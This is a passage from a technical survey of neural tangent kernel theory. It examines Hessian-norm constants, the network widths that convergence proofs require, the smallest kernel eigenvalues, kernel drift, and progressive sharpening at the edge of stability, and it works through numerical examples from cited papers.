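Banerjee and colleagues say that Liu and colleagues' constant grows like ρ³ᴸ, where ρ is the radius of the ball. For a fixed radius, however, the exponential growth comes from the starting weights, whose norm Liu and colleagues bound by 3√n. Moving the weights a distance ρ adds only ρ/√n to a layer's magnification, which vanishes as the width n grows. With Λ = 3 and five hidden layers, C₁ is about 7.4 million.

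Banerjee and colleagues replace this with a constant that is polynomial in L, provided that γ ≤ 1, where

γ = σ₁ + ρ/√n.

Here σ₁ is about twice the standard deviation of the starting weights, and ρ limits how far each hidden layer can move in spectral norm. No hidden weight matrix in this region has a norm above γ√n. For tanh and γ ≥ 1, their formula becomes

c = L(L²γ²ᴸ + Lγᴸ + 1)(1 + ρ₁)ψγᴸ⁻¹ + Lγ²ᴸ⁻¹,

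where ρ₁ limits how far the output weights can move and ψ bounds the second-order responses. With L = 5, γ = 1 and ρ₁ = 1, the polynomial in L is 155 and ψ is 1 + β, or 1.77. Hence c = 155 × 2 × 1.77 + 5, or about 554. The bound c/√n falls below 1 only above roughly 307,000 units per layer. With ten hidden layers, c is about 3,900 and the width needed is about 15 million.

The constant rises sharply with even a small increase in γ, reaching 19,400 for five hidden layers at γ = 1.2. The paper summarises the dependence on γ as γ²ᴸ, but ψ grows like γ³ᴸ⁻⁴, so the printed formula grows like γ⁶ᴸ⁻⁵. The formula multiplies the largest value of each factor, even though some factors peak in the first layer and others in the last.

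Most of this can be avoided by recording which layer each factor belongs to. The same estimates then bound the block for hidden layers j ≤ k by (1 + ρ₁)/√n times

β(γᴸ⁺ᵏ⁻² + … + γ²ᴸ⁻²), plus γᴸ⁻² if j ≠ k.

Each block that pairs a hidden layer with the output weights has norm at most γᴸ⁻¹/√n. As in the three-layer example, the largest eigenvalue of the small matrix of block norms bounds the whole norm. For five hidden layers and ρ₁ = 1:

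| γ | Printed constant | Width at which its bound reaches 1 | Constant from block norms | Width at which its bound reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 554 | 307,000 | 26 | 700 |
| 1.2 | 19,400 | 375 million | 81 | 6,500 |
| 2 | 3.3 billion | about 10¹⁹ | 3,000 | 9 million |

At γ = 1, tracking the terms more carefully is enough to make the constant 21 times smaller, which reduces it to 26. Much of this 26 comes from the worst point in the region, because the bound allows for the possibility that training puts the whole permitted change in the output weights on a single unit. At initialisation, the output weights form a random vector of length 1, so the derivative with respect to each unit is only about 1/n. The blocks between hidden layers are then negligible, and the norm is at most about √5/√n, or 2.2/√n.

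### What γ ≤ 1 assumes

The standard NTK parametrisation has weights of variance one, which gives γ ≈ 2, the last row of the table. Reaching γ ≤ 1, where the constant is polynomial in the depth, requires a standard deviation of about ½ or less. In a tanh network without biases, every hidden layer then at least halves the typical size of the activations, so they shrink exponentially with depth and are below 1/32 of the input's size after five layers.

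The output layer also differs, because Liu and colleagues give the output weights a total length of about √n, whereas Banerjee and colleagues fix it at 1. With length 1, the output at initialisation and its gradient with respect to the hidden weights are both of order 1/√n, so almost all of the tangent kernel comes from the output weights.

An appendix states without proof that the bound still holds up to logarithms if the output weights keep their usual length. This can't be true throughout the region in the theorem, where ρ may be a fixed fraction of √n. In a network with at least two hidden layers, adding a rank-one matrix of norm ρ to the top hidden layer's weights can connect one unit in the layer below to every unit in the top layer, in proportion to their output weights. When ρ is of order √n, the derivative of the output with respect to that one unit is then of order one instead of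 1/√n. If σ″ is not zero at that unit, the curvature in its incoming weights is also of order one, at any width. The claim remains plausible when ρ is constant, since the same change then gives a derivative of order 1/√n.

### Random layers and aligned layers

Multiplying the norms of successive layers is wasteful for random weights. The directions that one random matrix stretches most are unrelated to those that the next one stretches most. For k independent Gaussian n × n matrices, each divided by √n, the norm of the product tends to

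√((k + 1)ᵏ⁺¹/kᵏ).

With five matrices, the norm of the product is 3.9, whereas the product of the norms is 32. For a large number k of matrices, the first grows like √k and the second like 2ᵏ. At least in linear networks, then, the exponential dependence on depth comes from the method of proof, not from the random layers. This remains true when the weights move a fixed distance, since each normalised matrix shifts by only about 1/√n.

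*When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (2025) bounds the second-order change in the loss using the spectral norm of each layer's update, with constants that depend on the depth and on the layers' own norms. The bound is useful for comparing optimisers, but using it to determine whether a particular network is nearly linear would require evaluating the constants.

Trained layers can be aligned, and bounds built from products of their norms are then no longer loose. For deep linear networks at an optimum, *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) bounds the top eigenvalue of the loss Hessian by a sum over layers. Each term is the squared norm of the layers above times the squared norm of the layers below acting on the data. The paper also constructs a change in the weights that reaches the bound exactly. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* also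 obtains a bound that is exact at zero loss, for balanced linear networks.

For the residual part, *Depth, Not Data* (2026) gives a bound for deep linear networks that depends on the loss ℒ and not on the width. If D is the number of layers of weights, s the largest singular value of a layer and q the number of non-zero singular values, then under the paper's assumptions

‖R‖ ≤ sᴰ⁻² √(2D(D − 1)q) √ℒ.

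A chain of D single weights, all equal to 1, shows how tight the bound can be. For one example with error r and loss ½r², every off-diagonal entry of R is r and every diagonal entry is zero, so the norm is (D − 1)|r|. The bound is √(D(D − 1))|r|. With five layers, the norm is 4|r| and the bound is 4.47|r|, which is 12% too large. The chain has only one unit per layer, so there is no averaging across units, and its curvature grows linearly with depth.

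## How wide a network must be before the limit applies

A limit theorem describes what happens as n grows, but usually does not specify how large n has to be. Proofs that gradient descent fits the training data do give a width, because they must show that the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel's Gram matrix stays above zero throughout training. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) formalizes such a proof for two-layer tanh networks in Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only if every step checks. With 16 training examples, the theorem requires more than 10¹⁵ hidden units. Much of that number comes from the method of proof, but some of it comes from how hard the data are to fit.

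### An error budget

The network is

f(x) = (1/√n) Σⱼ aⱼ tanh(wⱼ·x + bⱼ).

Training changes a and w and leaves b fixed. Zhu draws n/2 hidden units at random and duplicates each one, giving the two units in each pair output weights of +1 and −1. Their contributions cancel, so the output starts at zero on every input and the initial errors are r = −y, where y is the vector of labels. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors, without the usual division by N, so under gradient descent with very small steps the errors obey dr/dt = −Θr, where Θ is the current Gram matrix. The squared length ‖r‖² therefore decays at a rate of at least twice the smallest eigenvalue of Θ.

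Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting matrix Θ̃. The proof allows random initial weights to lower the kernel's smallest eigenvalue by up to λ₀/2, and the kernel's drift during training to lower it by up to another λ₀/4. The eigenvalue therefore stays at or above λ₀/4, which gives ‖r(t)‖² ≤ ‖y‖²e^(−λ₀t/2) with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

### Small eigenvalues need more width

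Weyl's inequality bounds how far an error in the kernel can shift its eigenvalues. If Θ = Θ̃ + E, every eigenvalue of Θ lies within ‖E‖ of the corresponding eigenvalue of Θ̃. This bound is the same for all eigenvalues, so it is much larger relative to the small ones.

Zhu's 16 inputs are random points on the unit sphere in eight dimensions. Over ten draws of the inputs, the smallest eigenvalue, λ₀, was between 0.048 and 0.066. The average eigenvalue is about 0.86, so the largest is at least that. A kernel error of norm 0.06 therefore changes the largest eigenvalue by at most 7%, but it can reduce λ₀ to zero.

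The gap widens with more data. Under the power law for ReLU kernels in three dimensions, the j-th eigenvalue falls like j^(−4/3), so an error equal to 1% of the top eigenvalue is already as large as the 32nd. The random error falls like 1/√n, where n is the width. Weyl's inequality bounds the shift in each eigenvalue by the size of this error, and reducing that bound to the size of the thousandth eigenvalue would take 10,000 times the width that gives 1% accuracy at the top. The limit can therefore predict the sharpness of a network that is far too narrow for this bound to guarantee its small eigenvalues.

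### Concentration at initialisation

The initial Gram matrix is an average of n/2 independent matrices, one for each pair of units. Zhu bounds its distance from Θ̃ with the matrix Bernstein inequality. For a sum of independent random matrices Xᵢ with mean zero and norm at most R, the probability that the sum has norm t or more is at most

4N exp(−t²/(2v + 2Rt/3)),

where v bounds the norm of the summed averages of Xᵢ².

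The usual choice for v is R² times the number of matrices, as if every matrix had the largest possible norm and stretched the same direction. Computing the average of Xᵢ² directly gives a much smaller v. For a kernel error of at most 0.3, this reduces the required width by a factor of 36 to 53 with 16 examples and 94 to 121 with 32. The sharper term is classical, and Zhu credits the formal proof only with showing that the usual choice is loose, since Lean treats v as an explicit input. Lean checks the inequality but not the value of v, which is a numerical estimate.

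An error of 0.3 is about five times λ₀, so the kernel could still be singular at these widths. The following table gives widths for 16 examples and a probability of 99%. The last row comes from applying a different inequality to the same matrices.

| Guarantee | Method | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel within 0.3 of its limit | Bernstein, usual v | 400,000 |
| Kernel within 0.3 of its limit | Bernstein, sharper v | 7,500 to 11,200 |
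| Kernel within λ₀/2 of its limit | Bernstein, usual v | 33 to 61 million |
| Kernel within λ₀/2 of its limit | Bernstein, sharper v | 0.55 to 1.4 million |
| Smallest eigenvalue at least λ₀/2 | Matrix Chernoff | 47,000 to 64,000 |

The full theorem still uses the usual v and treats the kernel's two terms separately, which raises the required width to about 180 to 270 million units.

The matrix Chernoff inequality gives a smaller width than the Bernstein inequality because it bounds only the smallest eigenvalue from below, which is all the proof needs, while Bernstein controls the error in every direction. Let u be the bottom eigenvector of Θ̃. Each pair of units contributes a non-negative number to uᵀΘu, which is at most 2N = 32 and has mean λ₀. Its variance is at most its maximum times its mean, or about 1.6, whereas the usual Bernstein term uses 32², or 1,024. The Chernoff width is of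 order N log(N)/λ₀ instead of N² log(N)/λ₀², so a factor of several thousand at this step is an artefact of the proof. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) quotes a condition of the same form as the Chernoff one for a two-layer ReLU network.

### How small λ₀ can be

Zhu assumes that λ₀ is positive, which is not always true. For example, if every unit started with zero weights and bias, the limiting kernel would be the Gram matrix of the inputs, which is singular whenever there are more examples than input dimensions. For Gaussian weights without biases, earlier theorems guarantee a positive λ₀ for ReLU and tanh if no two inputs are parallel.

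The smallest eigenvalue, λ₀, depends on how close the inputs lie to one another. In the two-layer ReLU kernel above, two inputs of equal length at a small angle φ give a 2 × 2 block with diagonal entries of 1 and off-diagonal entries of about 1 − φ/2π. The block's smaller eigenvalue is about φ/2π, and λ₀ cannot exceed it. One pair of images 1° apart therefore keeps λ₀ below 0.003, whatever the other images look like. For a smooth activation such as tanh, the block's smaller eigenvalue shrinks like φ², so close pairs lower this bound even further.

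*Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (2024) gives upper and lower bounds on the NTK's smallest eigenvalue for ReLU networks, in terms of how close the inputs are to being collinear. The bounds hold even if the input dimension stays fixed while N grows. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* gives a deterministic lower bound for data with a known minimum separation.

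Random inputs in high dimensions are an easier case because they are nearly perpendicular. In *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Nguyen, Mondelli and Montufar (2020) study deep ReLU networks on random inputs whose squared length is about d, the input dimension. They prove that λ₀ is at least of order d and at most of order Ld if N grows no faster than some power of d. The proof expands the ReLU kernel in powers of the inner products between inputs. For two different inputs, the r-th power of the normalised inner product has size about d^(−r/2), so the N − 1 off-diagonal entries in a row add up to less than the diagonal entry when N is well below d^(r/2).

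The constant in the lower bound is the squared r-th Hermite coefficient of ReLU, which measures how much of the function is a polynomial of degree r. It is 0.080 for r = 2, where the proof allows N up to about d^0.75. It falls to 0.0066 for r = 4, where N can be up to about d^1.75, and to 0.0020 for r = 6, where N can be up to about d^2.75. The bound is tight in its power of d, but its constant falls quickly as the data set grows.

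The same paper shows that a proof that works entry by entry can require much more width than necessary. To keep the Frobenius error below λ₀/2, each of the N² entries must be accurate to λ₀/(2N). With a known convergence rate for single entries, this requires about N⁴ units in every layer. Nguyen and colleagues avoid comparing the Gram matrix with its limit. The matrix is a sum of positive semidefinite matrices, one for each layer of weights, so a positive lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of any one of them is enough. They obtain this bound when any single layer has about N units, up to logarithmic factors, even if the other layers are much narrower. With common initialisations, the lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue matches the upper bound up to a constant factor.

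### Drift during training

The drift step has to avoid circular reasoning, because the weights move little only if the errors decay quickly, but the proof of quick decay assumes that the weights, and with them the kernel, move little. Zhu does this by considering the first moment at which the kernel has changed by the maximum the proof allows. Until then, the errors decay at the guaranteed rate, which bounds how far each unit can have moved. In a wide enough network, that distance is too short to change the kernel by the maximum, so the kernel always stays within the allowed range.

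For tanh, inputs of length 1 and labels of size 1, the formulas in the Lean code come to the following. Each unit moves at most 12N/(λ₀√n), and the norm of the kernel changes by at most 14N times that distance. This change must stay below λ₀/4, which requires

n > 450,000 N⁴/λ₀⁴.

At N = 16 and λ₀ = 0.05, N⁴ is about 66,000 and 1/λ₀⁴ is 160,000, so the product is 4.7 × 10¹⁵. Zhu reports 2.5 to 5.4 × 10¹⁵ for 16 examples and 1.0 to 5.5 × 10¹⁶ for 32.

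Part of this width is avoidable. The estimate lets every unit move the maximum distance at once, which adds up to a Euclidean distance of roughly 3,800. Gradient flow cannot travel that far. The weights move at speed ‖Jᵀr‖, while ‖r‖ falls at the rate ‖Jᵀr‖²/‖r‖. As long as the smallest eigenvalue is at least λ₀/4, ‖Jᵀr‖ is at least ½√λ₀‖r‖, so every unit of distance lowers ‖r‖ by at least ½√λ₀. The whole path is then no longer than 2‖y‖/√λ₀, or about 36. Because the kernel is an average over units, its change depends on their average movement, which is at most the length of the path divided by √n. With Zhu's other constants, this gives

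n > 12,500 N³/λ₀³,

or about 4 × 10¹¹. That is still an enormous width, but it is more than 10,000 times smaller.

The paired initialisation also makes the kernel's rate of change zero at the start of training. The two copies of a unit start with equal incoming weights and opposite output weights. Gradient descent initially moves their incoming weights in opposite directions and their output weights in the same direction, so their effects on the kernel cancel exactly. The proof does not use this cancellation, because its bound adds up the absolute changes of all units.

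Some dependence on λ₀ is real, because certain labels are hard to fit. For two inputs 1° apart under the two-layer ReLU kernel, the weights of a linearised network that starts with zero output must move a distance of about 1 to fit the labels 1 and 1, but about 27 to fit 1 and −1. A bound that holds for all labels has to allow for the longer distance, even though similar images usually have the same label.

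### Which distance the Hessian bound uses

Zhu also found that the norm of the output's Hessian depends on how one measures a change in the parameters. The norm is of order 1/√n in Euclidean distance, as in the bounds of Liu and colleagues, but of order √n if one measures the change by the largest movement of any single unit. These results are consistent because when all n units move by 1, the Euclidean distance is √n, and its square times 1/√n is √n.

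Zhu concludes that a Taylor expansion in the largest-movement norm cannot show that the linearisation error shrinks like 1/√n. This is correct if the available bound on the movement is only of order one. But Zhu's theorem limits each unit's movement to a multiple of 1/√n. Squaring that distance and multiplying by √n again gives a term of order 1/√n, so either norm works if the proof uses the bound on movement in that norm.

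### Widths in other proofs

For two-layer ReLU networks in which only the incoming weights are trained, successive proofs lowered the required width from N⁶/λ₀⁴ to N⁴/λ₀⁴ and then to N²/λ₀². With N = 16, λ₀ = 0.05 and all constants set to 1, these widths are about 3 × 10¹², 10¹⁰ and 10⁵ units. *Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization* (Munteanu, Omlor and colleagues, 2022) proved the N²/λ₀² bound using paired units. It also gave a lower bound of order N, since the network has to memorise N points.

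The exponents halve because Munteanu and colleagues also remove the network's 1/√n prefactor. The kernel of a ReLU network changes when units switch on or off, and the share of units that switch is proportional to how far each one moves. With the prefactor, each unit moves about N/(λ₀√n). This must be smaller than λ₀/N, which gives n > N⁴/λ₀⁴. Without the prefactor, the same movement changes the output √n times as much, so each unit moves only N/(λ₀n), and the condition becomes n > N²/λ₀². Independent initial weights would then produce a very large output, but the pairs keep it at zero. This improvement doesn't apply to Zhu's network, which keeps the prefactor.

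The early guarantees for deep ReLU networks required much greater widths. *A Convergence Theory Towards Practical Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Noy, Xu and colleagues, 2021) lists earlier conditions of order N²⁶L³⁸, N²⁴L¹² and N⁸L¹². For N = 1,000 examples and L = 10 layers, with constants set to 1, these are 10¹¹⁶, 10⁸⁴ and 10³⁶ units. Even the mildest condition would imply about 10¹⁷² parameters for a 1,001-layer network trained on the ImageNet image collection.

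Noy and colleagues reduce the condition to N²L, or 10⁷ in the same example, by training a surrogate network. In the surrogate, a separate set of random weights determines which units are active on which examples, and this pattern stays fixed throughout training. They then convert the trained surrogate into a ReLU network with the same outputs on the training set. The large exponents for ordinary ReLU networks thus come mostly from the difficulty of controlling which units switch, a difficulty the surrogate avoids but does not solve. On one synthetic problem, networks narrower than N²L did not reach zero loss, which Noy and colleagues take as a hint that their condition may be tight.

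### Corrections of order 1/n

Expansions in powers of 1/n predict much smaller departures from the limit than these proofs allow. Dyer and Gur-Ari apply their counting rule to the kernel's rate of change under squared loss. The average rate has the same structure as Tr(GR), with one group of three derivatives and one unattached output, so its exponent is also −1. In networks with three hidden layers, the fitted exponents were −0.98 for linear, −1.03 for ReLU and −1.01 for tanh activations.

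The same rule covers all higher time derivatives. If the kernel's Taylor series in time can be combined with the large-width limit, the kernel therefore drifts by order 1/n on average by any fixed training time. The original theorem for the tangent kernel gave 1/√n. Dyer and Gur-Ari trained networks on two MNIST classes for 1,024 steps, and the average drift fell like 1/n, as predicted.

They also derive a formula for this leading correction. The errors and a function of three inputs determine how fast the kernel changes, and the errors and a function of four inputs determine how fast the function of three inputs changes. The function of four inputs stays constant to order 1/n, so the initial values of the kernel and both functions determine the correction.

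In wide networks, random variation in the kernel at initialisation should be larger than its drift during training. For deep linear networks, Dyer and Gur-Ari prove that the variance of the kernel is of order 1/n, so one network typically differs from the average by order 1/√n. Under their counting rule, the drift has a mean and standard deviation of order 1/n. Zhu's widths suggest the opposite, since the drift condition requires a width about ten million times larger than the concentration condition does. The counting rule cannot determine how wide a network must be, because it gives no constants and treats the number of examples as fixed.

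### Depth relative to width

Expansions in 1/n also hold the depth fixed. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, let the depth grow as well and find that the ratio L/n controls the corrections. For a randomly initialised ReLU network with L layers, they prove that

E[Θ(x, x)²] / E[Θ(x, x)]²

is of order exp(5L/n), up to constants that depend on neither L nor n.

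The 5 comes from the variance that each layer introduces. With the usual scaling, a ReLU layer multiplies the squared length of its input by the average of 2·max(z, 0)² over n Gaussian numbers z. Each term has mean 1 and second moment 6, so its variance is 5 and the average has variance 5/n. After L layers, the squared length has been multiplied by L such factors, so its second moment is (1 + 5/n)ᴸ, or about exp(5L/n), times the square of its mean.

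At a width of 1,000, the relative standard deviation of this squared length is about 23% after ten layers and 81% after a hundred. Keeping it near 10% requires a width about 500 times the depth. Inputs that point in similar directions have nearly the same random factors, so much of the kernel scales up or down together. This error can therefore change the top eigenvalue substantially, unlike the errors that matter only for λ₀.

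Drift also grows with depth. Hanin and Nica consider one gradient step on a single example with squared loss. Relative to the kernel's mean, its average change is proportional to the learning rate and of order

(L²/(nd)) exp(5L/n),

where d is the input dimension. At a width of 1,000, going from 10 to 100 layers raises this expression about 157 times. If L and d stay fixed, it falls like 1/n, in agreement with Dyer and Gur-Ari.

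*Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* tests how much the depth effect depends on the initial weights by estimating the same ratio from 200 random initialisations for each setting. The ratio grew exponentially with L/n in the chaotic phase and stayed close to 1 at every depth in the ordered phase. On the border between the phases, the standard deviation was smaller than the mean but still a noticeable fraction of it. An earlier guarantee for ReLU networks required a width of order L⁶ log L, whereas these measurements and Hanin and Nica's theorem indicate that the width needs to grow only in proportion to L.

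### Tests of trained networks

The same paper's finding that the kernel barely changes in the ordered phase comes from networks of width 256, trained on 128 MNIST images. This is weaker support for the theory than it looks, because most ordered networks with 20 layers could not reach a low loss, and the kernel of a network that barely learns is unlikely to change much.

The paper also measures the change in the Frobenius norm, which depends mostly on the largest eigenvalues. For N = 128, r = 0.5 and 20 layers, the earlier formulas for the ordered phase give a largest eigenvalue of about 256 and put the others at around 0.00002. A 1% change in the Frobenius norm could be 100,000 times as large as the small eigenvalues. The test therefore supports the limit for the outliers but provides almost no information about λ₀.

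Wenger and colleagues separately tested two conditions that together guarantee fast convergence of natural gradient descent, which rescales the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. The first is that the smallest eigenvalue λ of the initial Gram matrix is positive. The second is that the Jacobian changes by no more than √λ/6 anywhere within a distance 3‖r‖/√λ of the initial weights, where r is the vector of initial errors.

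With 16 examples and a two-layer ReLU network, the smallest eigenvalue rose sharply at a width of about 500, but the Jacobian condition still failed at 10 million. The inputs make this a hard case. They are points in a square, rescaled to length 1, so all 16 lie on a quarter of a circle and some pair must be within 6° of each other. As a result, λ₀ can be at most 0.017, and the distance in the second condition is at least about 23 times the size of the initial errors.

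The kink in ReLU slows convergence further. Switching a unit on or off requires a movement of |w·x|. About nδ units have |w·x| below a small number δ, and switching all of them requires a squared distance of about nδ³. For a fixed distance, δ and the share of switched units therefore shrink like n^(−1/3). The change in the Jacobian is the square root of that share, so in the worst case it falls like n^(−1/6), and reducing it tenfold requires a network a million times wider. Wenger and colleagues tried random perturbations, which spread the movement over all units and should change the Jacobian by only about n^(−1/4), but even these violated the condition.

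If the condition fails, fast convergence is no longer guaranteed, but training may still be fast and stay in the kernel regime. The test of a WideResNet, a convolutional network with extra channels, has the same limitation. On 400 CIFAR-10 images, the smallest eigenvalue was positive even at small widths, but the change in the Jacobian was many orders of magnitude too large to meet the condition, and it grew with more data.

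More direct evidence comes from how far the weights move in training. Wenger and colleagues trained networks on several tasks in succession and measured the distance from the initial weights, relative to the length of the initial weight vector. This relative distance approached zero as a two-layer ReLU network was widened, as the limit predicts, but it stayed large for WideResNets trained to high accuracy, even at widths beyond those used in practice. These networks used the NTK parametrisation, in which training should become lazy at infinite width, so even the widest WideResNets were too narrow for the limit to apply.

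## How training with feature learning moves the spectrum

In the fixed-data limit the tangent kernel stays constant, so for squared loss the large Hessian eigenvalues do too. Yet the sharpness of an ordinary image classifier can rise several hundredfold during training. Finite width and the choice of limit each explain part of this mismatch. If the network's output is small enough at the start, the kernel keeps changing however wide the network is, and the residual part R keeps a finite spectral norm.

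### Dividing the output by √n

Take a network in the NTK parametrisation and divide its output by √n. The Gauss–Newton part G contains products of two first derivatives, so it shrinks by a factor of n. R contains single second derivatives, so it shrinks by only √n. To keep the outputs changing at the same speed, multiply the learning rate by n, which has the same effect as multiplying the whole Hessian by n. The matrix that now governs training is

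G + √n R,

where G and R are the matrices from before, with the derivatives of the loss taken at the new output. This is the mean-field scaling, also known as the maximal update parametrisation (μP). Below, the eigenvalues for this scaling include the factor n, and η is the learning rate before the multiplication, so the stability ceiling on the sharpness is still 2/η.

Jacot and colleagues use this rescaling to find the first two moments of the Hessian at initialisation. The k-th moment of R grows by a factor of n^(k/2), so R dominates both. The output starts near zero, which makes the error on each example equal to minus its label. For squared loss and one output, Tr(H²)/n therefore tends to

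(1/N²) Σᵢⱼ yᵢyⱼ Υ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

while Tr(H)/√n tends to a Gaussian random number with mean zero. Both statements rest on a conjecture, because the underlying theorem sends the layers to infinity one after another and the rescaling needs layers of equal width. Jacot and colleagues expect the higher moments and the spectral norm of R not to vanish, but they give no formula for them and no result for the Hessian during training.

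### Sharpening in an exact model

The two-layer linear model with one training example shows what those two moments leave out. Let c be the number that divides the output, so that

f = (1/(c√n)) Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ,

with c = 1 in the NTK parametrisation and c = √n in the mean-field scaling. After the learning rate is multiplied by c², the kernel is still λ = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ² + bᵢ²), which starts near 2. The eigenvalues of R are ±cr/√n, where r = f − y is the error. With very small steps, the output and the kernel obey

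df/dt = −λr and dλ/dt = −4c²rf/n.

It follows that λ² − 4c²f²/n never changes. If the output starts at 0 and ends at the target y, the kernel ends at

λ = 2√(1 + c²y²/n).

The table compares the two scalings for n = 10,000, y = 1 and a starting output of zero.

| | NTK parametrisation | Mean-field scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Top eigenvalue of G at the start | 2 | 2 |
| Eigenvalues of R at the start | ±0.01 | ±1 |
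| Tr(R²) at the start | 2 | 20,000 |
| Top eigenvalue of H at the start | 2.00005 | 2.41 |
| Top eigenvalue of H at the end | 2.0001 | 2.83 |

In the mean-field scaling, the Frobenius norm of R is about 70 times that of G, but R's spectral norm is only half of G's. The second moment comes almost entirely from 20,000 eigenvalues of moderate size, so it gives little information about the sharpness. At the start of training, the sharpness computed from the kernel alone is also off by 0.41 at every width. By the end of training R has vanished, and the growth of the kernel accounts for the whole rise in sharpness. The kernel grows more when the target is larger. With y = 5, it grows from 2 to 10.2 in the mean-field scaling, but only to 2.0025 in the NTK parametrisation.

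### The climb towards 2/η

Cohen and colleagues call the rise in sharpness during training progressive sharpening. To separate it from the effects of large steps, they approximated gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, with a Runge–Kutta solver. For a VGG network with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 on the way to 99% training accuracy.

If the kernel stayed fixed, the top eigenvalue of G could not grow by the measured factor of about 350. With squared loss, it would not grow at all. With cross-entropy and ten classes, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's curvature matrix is 0.1 when all classes have equal probability and never exceeds 0.5, so the top eigenvalue of G could grow at most about fivefold if the network started near equal probabilities.

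Staying below the ceiling of 2/η throughout training would have required a learning rate η under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. Cohen and colleagues trained the same network in 329 steps at a learning rate of 0.16, where the ceiling is only 12.5. They call training at this ceiling the edge of stability. The large steps led to a much flatter region than gradient flow reached.

Two further experiments show that the learning rate limits the sharpness. Cohen and colleagues trained a tanh network with two hidden layers of 200 units at η = 2/200 until the sharpness reached its ceiling of 200. When they cut η to 2/300, the sharpness immediately began rising again and stopped near the new ceiling of 300. They also switched from the real loss to its local quadratic approximation at several points in training. When they switched before the sharpness reached the ceiling, the two losses followed nearly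 the same curve. When they switched later, the quadratic loss soon diverged, while the real loss kept falling unevenly.

With cross-entropy, the sharpness usually drops near the end of training as the predictions become confident. In these experiments, the largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ/N, which leaves out the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs, kept rising during the drop. So a drop in sharpness is not evidence that the kernel has stopped changing.

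### Why training survives at the edge

Why doesn't training diverge once the sharpness passes 2/η? *Self-Stabilization* (2022) gives an explanation based on the third derivatives of the loss. Suppose the weights have moved a distance x along the top eigenvector v. The gradient there is approximately

∇ℒ + λxv + ½x²∇λ,

where λ is the sharpness. At the edge, x changes sign at every step, so the middle term averages out. The last term depends on x² and does not, so gradient descent also moves in the direction that lowers the sharpness. The larger the oscillation, the stronger this effect, until the sharpness falls below 2/η and the oscillation dies down.

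The linear model shows how the correction depends on width. If the error alternates between r and −r, one step lowers the kernel on average by

(c²/n) ηr²(4 − ηλ),

or 2ηr²c²/n at the edge. In the mean-field scaling this is 2ηr² at every width, so errors of ordinary size are enough. In the NTK parametrisation, the error has to grow to order √n before the kernel falls noticeably, as in the large-step example of Lewkowycz and colleagues.

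This mechanism explains why the sharpness stops rising, but *Self-Stabilization* assumes progressive sharpening and does not explain its cause. In the linear model, the sharpness rises because fitting a large target from a small output requires larger weights, which increase the kernel. It is unclear whether the same explanation holds for deep non-linear networks. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) review several theories, including the central flow, a differential equation for the path of the weights averaged over the oscillations. They conclude that a unified understanding is still lacking.

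### How sharpness depends on width

Cohen and colleagues trained tanh networks with two hidden layers of 32 to 1,024 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using gradient flow, cross-entropy loss and five random starts per width. In the NTK parametrisation, both the peak sharpness and its ratio to the initial value fell as width increased. The standard parametrisation showed a similar trend, though the change from 512 to 1,024 units was too noisy to interpret. Sharpening was also stronger in deeper networks and with more training examples.

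They expect the ratio to tend to 1 at infinite width. That prediction is exact only for squared loss, because under cross-entropy G can change even when the kernel is fixed.

*Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer* (Noci, Meterez et al., 2024) compares the two scalings in small convolutional networks of several widths, trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy. In the NTK parametrisation, wider networks reached a lower sharpness, and the best learning rate changed with width. Under μP, the sharpness followed nearly the same curve at every width and settled near 2/η, and the best learning rate stayed the same. The next few eigenvalues also agreed across widths, but smaller ones varied more, especially early in training.

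This agreement is weaker evidence for an infinite-width limit than it looks, because the ceiling 2/η does not depend on width, so any network that reaches it will have about the same sharpness. Noci and colleagues' other measurements support this reading. They used a network of width 4,096 as a stand-in for the limit and found that narrower networks approached its sharpness as training went on, while the gap in the largest kernel eigenvalue grew roughly as the square of the training time and the gap in the loss also grew. The sharpness gap can shrink while the kernel gap grows under cross-entropy, because more confident predictions offset a larger kernel, but this could not happen under squared loss once R was small.

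The 2/η ceiling doesn't fully explain why sharpness curves agree, because in residual networks with suitably scaled blocks the curves agreed across depths while lying below it. When each block contained two layers instead of one, the curves didn't agree across depths and learning rates didn't transfer.

Noci and colleagues prove part of the pattern for two-layer linear networks. Under μP, the equations for the output and the kernel do not contain the width, so width matters only through the random starting values, whose error shrinks like 1/√n. They also bound the gap between the sharpness and the top kernel eigenvalue. In the example above, the bound is 1 at the start of training and the true gap is 0.41, and both fall to zero as the network fits its target. They also show that the final sharpness is close to 2/η, but this result assumes that training ends at the boundary of stability, so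 it cannot explain why training reaches that boundary.

### Bulk, outlier or heavy tail

The sharpness is a single eigenvalue, and the rest of the kernel spectrum can behave differently. In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, Wang, Engel and colleagues (2023) tracked whole spectra in the proportional limit. Their main example is a network with one hidden layer of 1,500 tanh units, trained on 2,000 Gaussian inputs in 1,000 dimensions with noisy labels that depend mostly on a single direction of the input. They started four training runs from the same weights.

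| Training method | Learning rate | Kernel spectrum after training | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent | 5 | Unchanged | 0.364 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.1 | Unchanged | 0.369 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 22 | Bulk with an outlier | 0.238 |
| Adam | 0.092 | Heavy tail | 0.211 |
| Predictor from the initial kernel | – | – | 0.319 |

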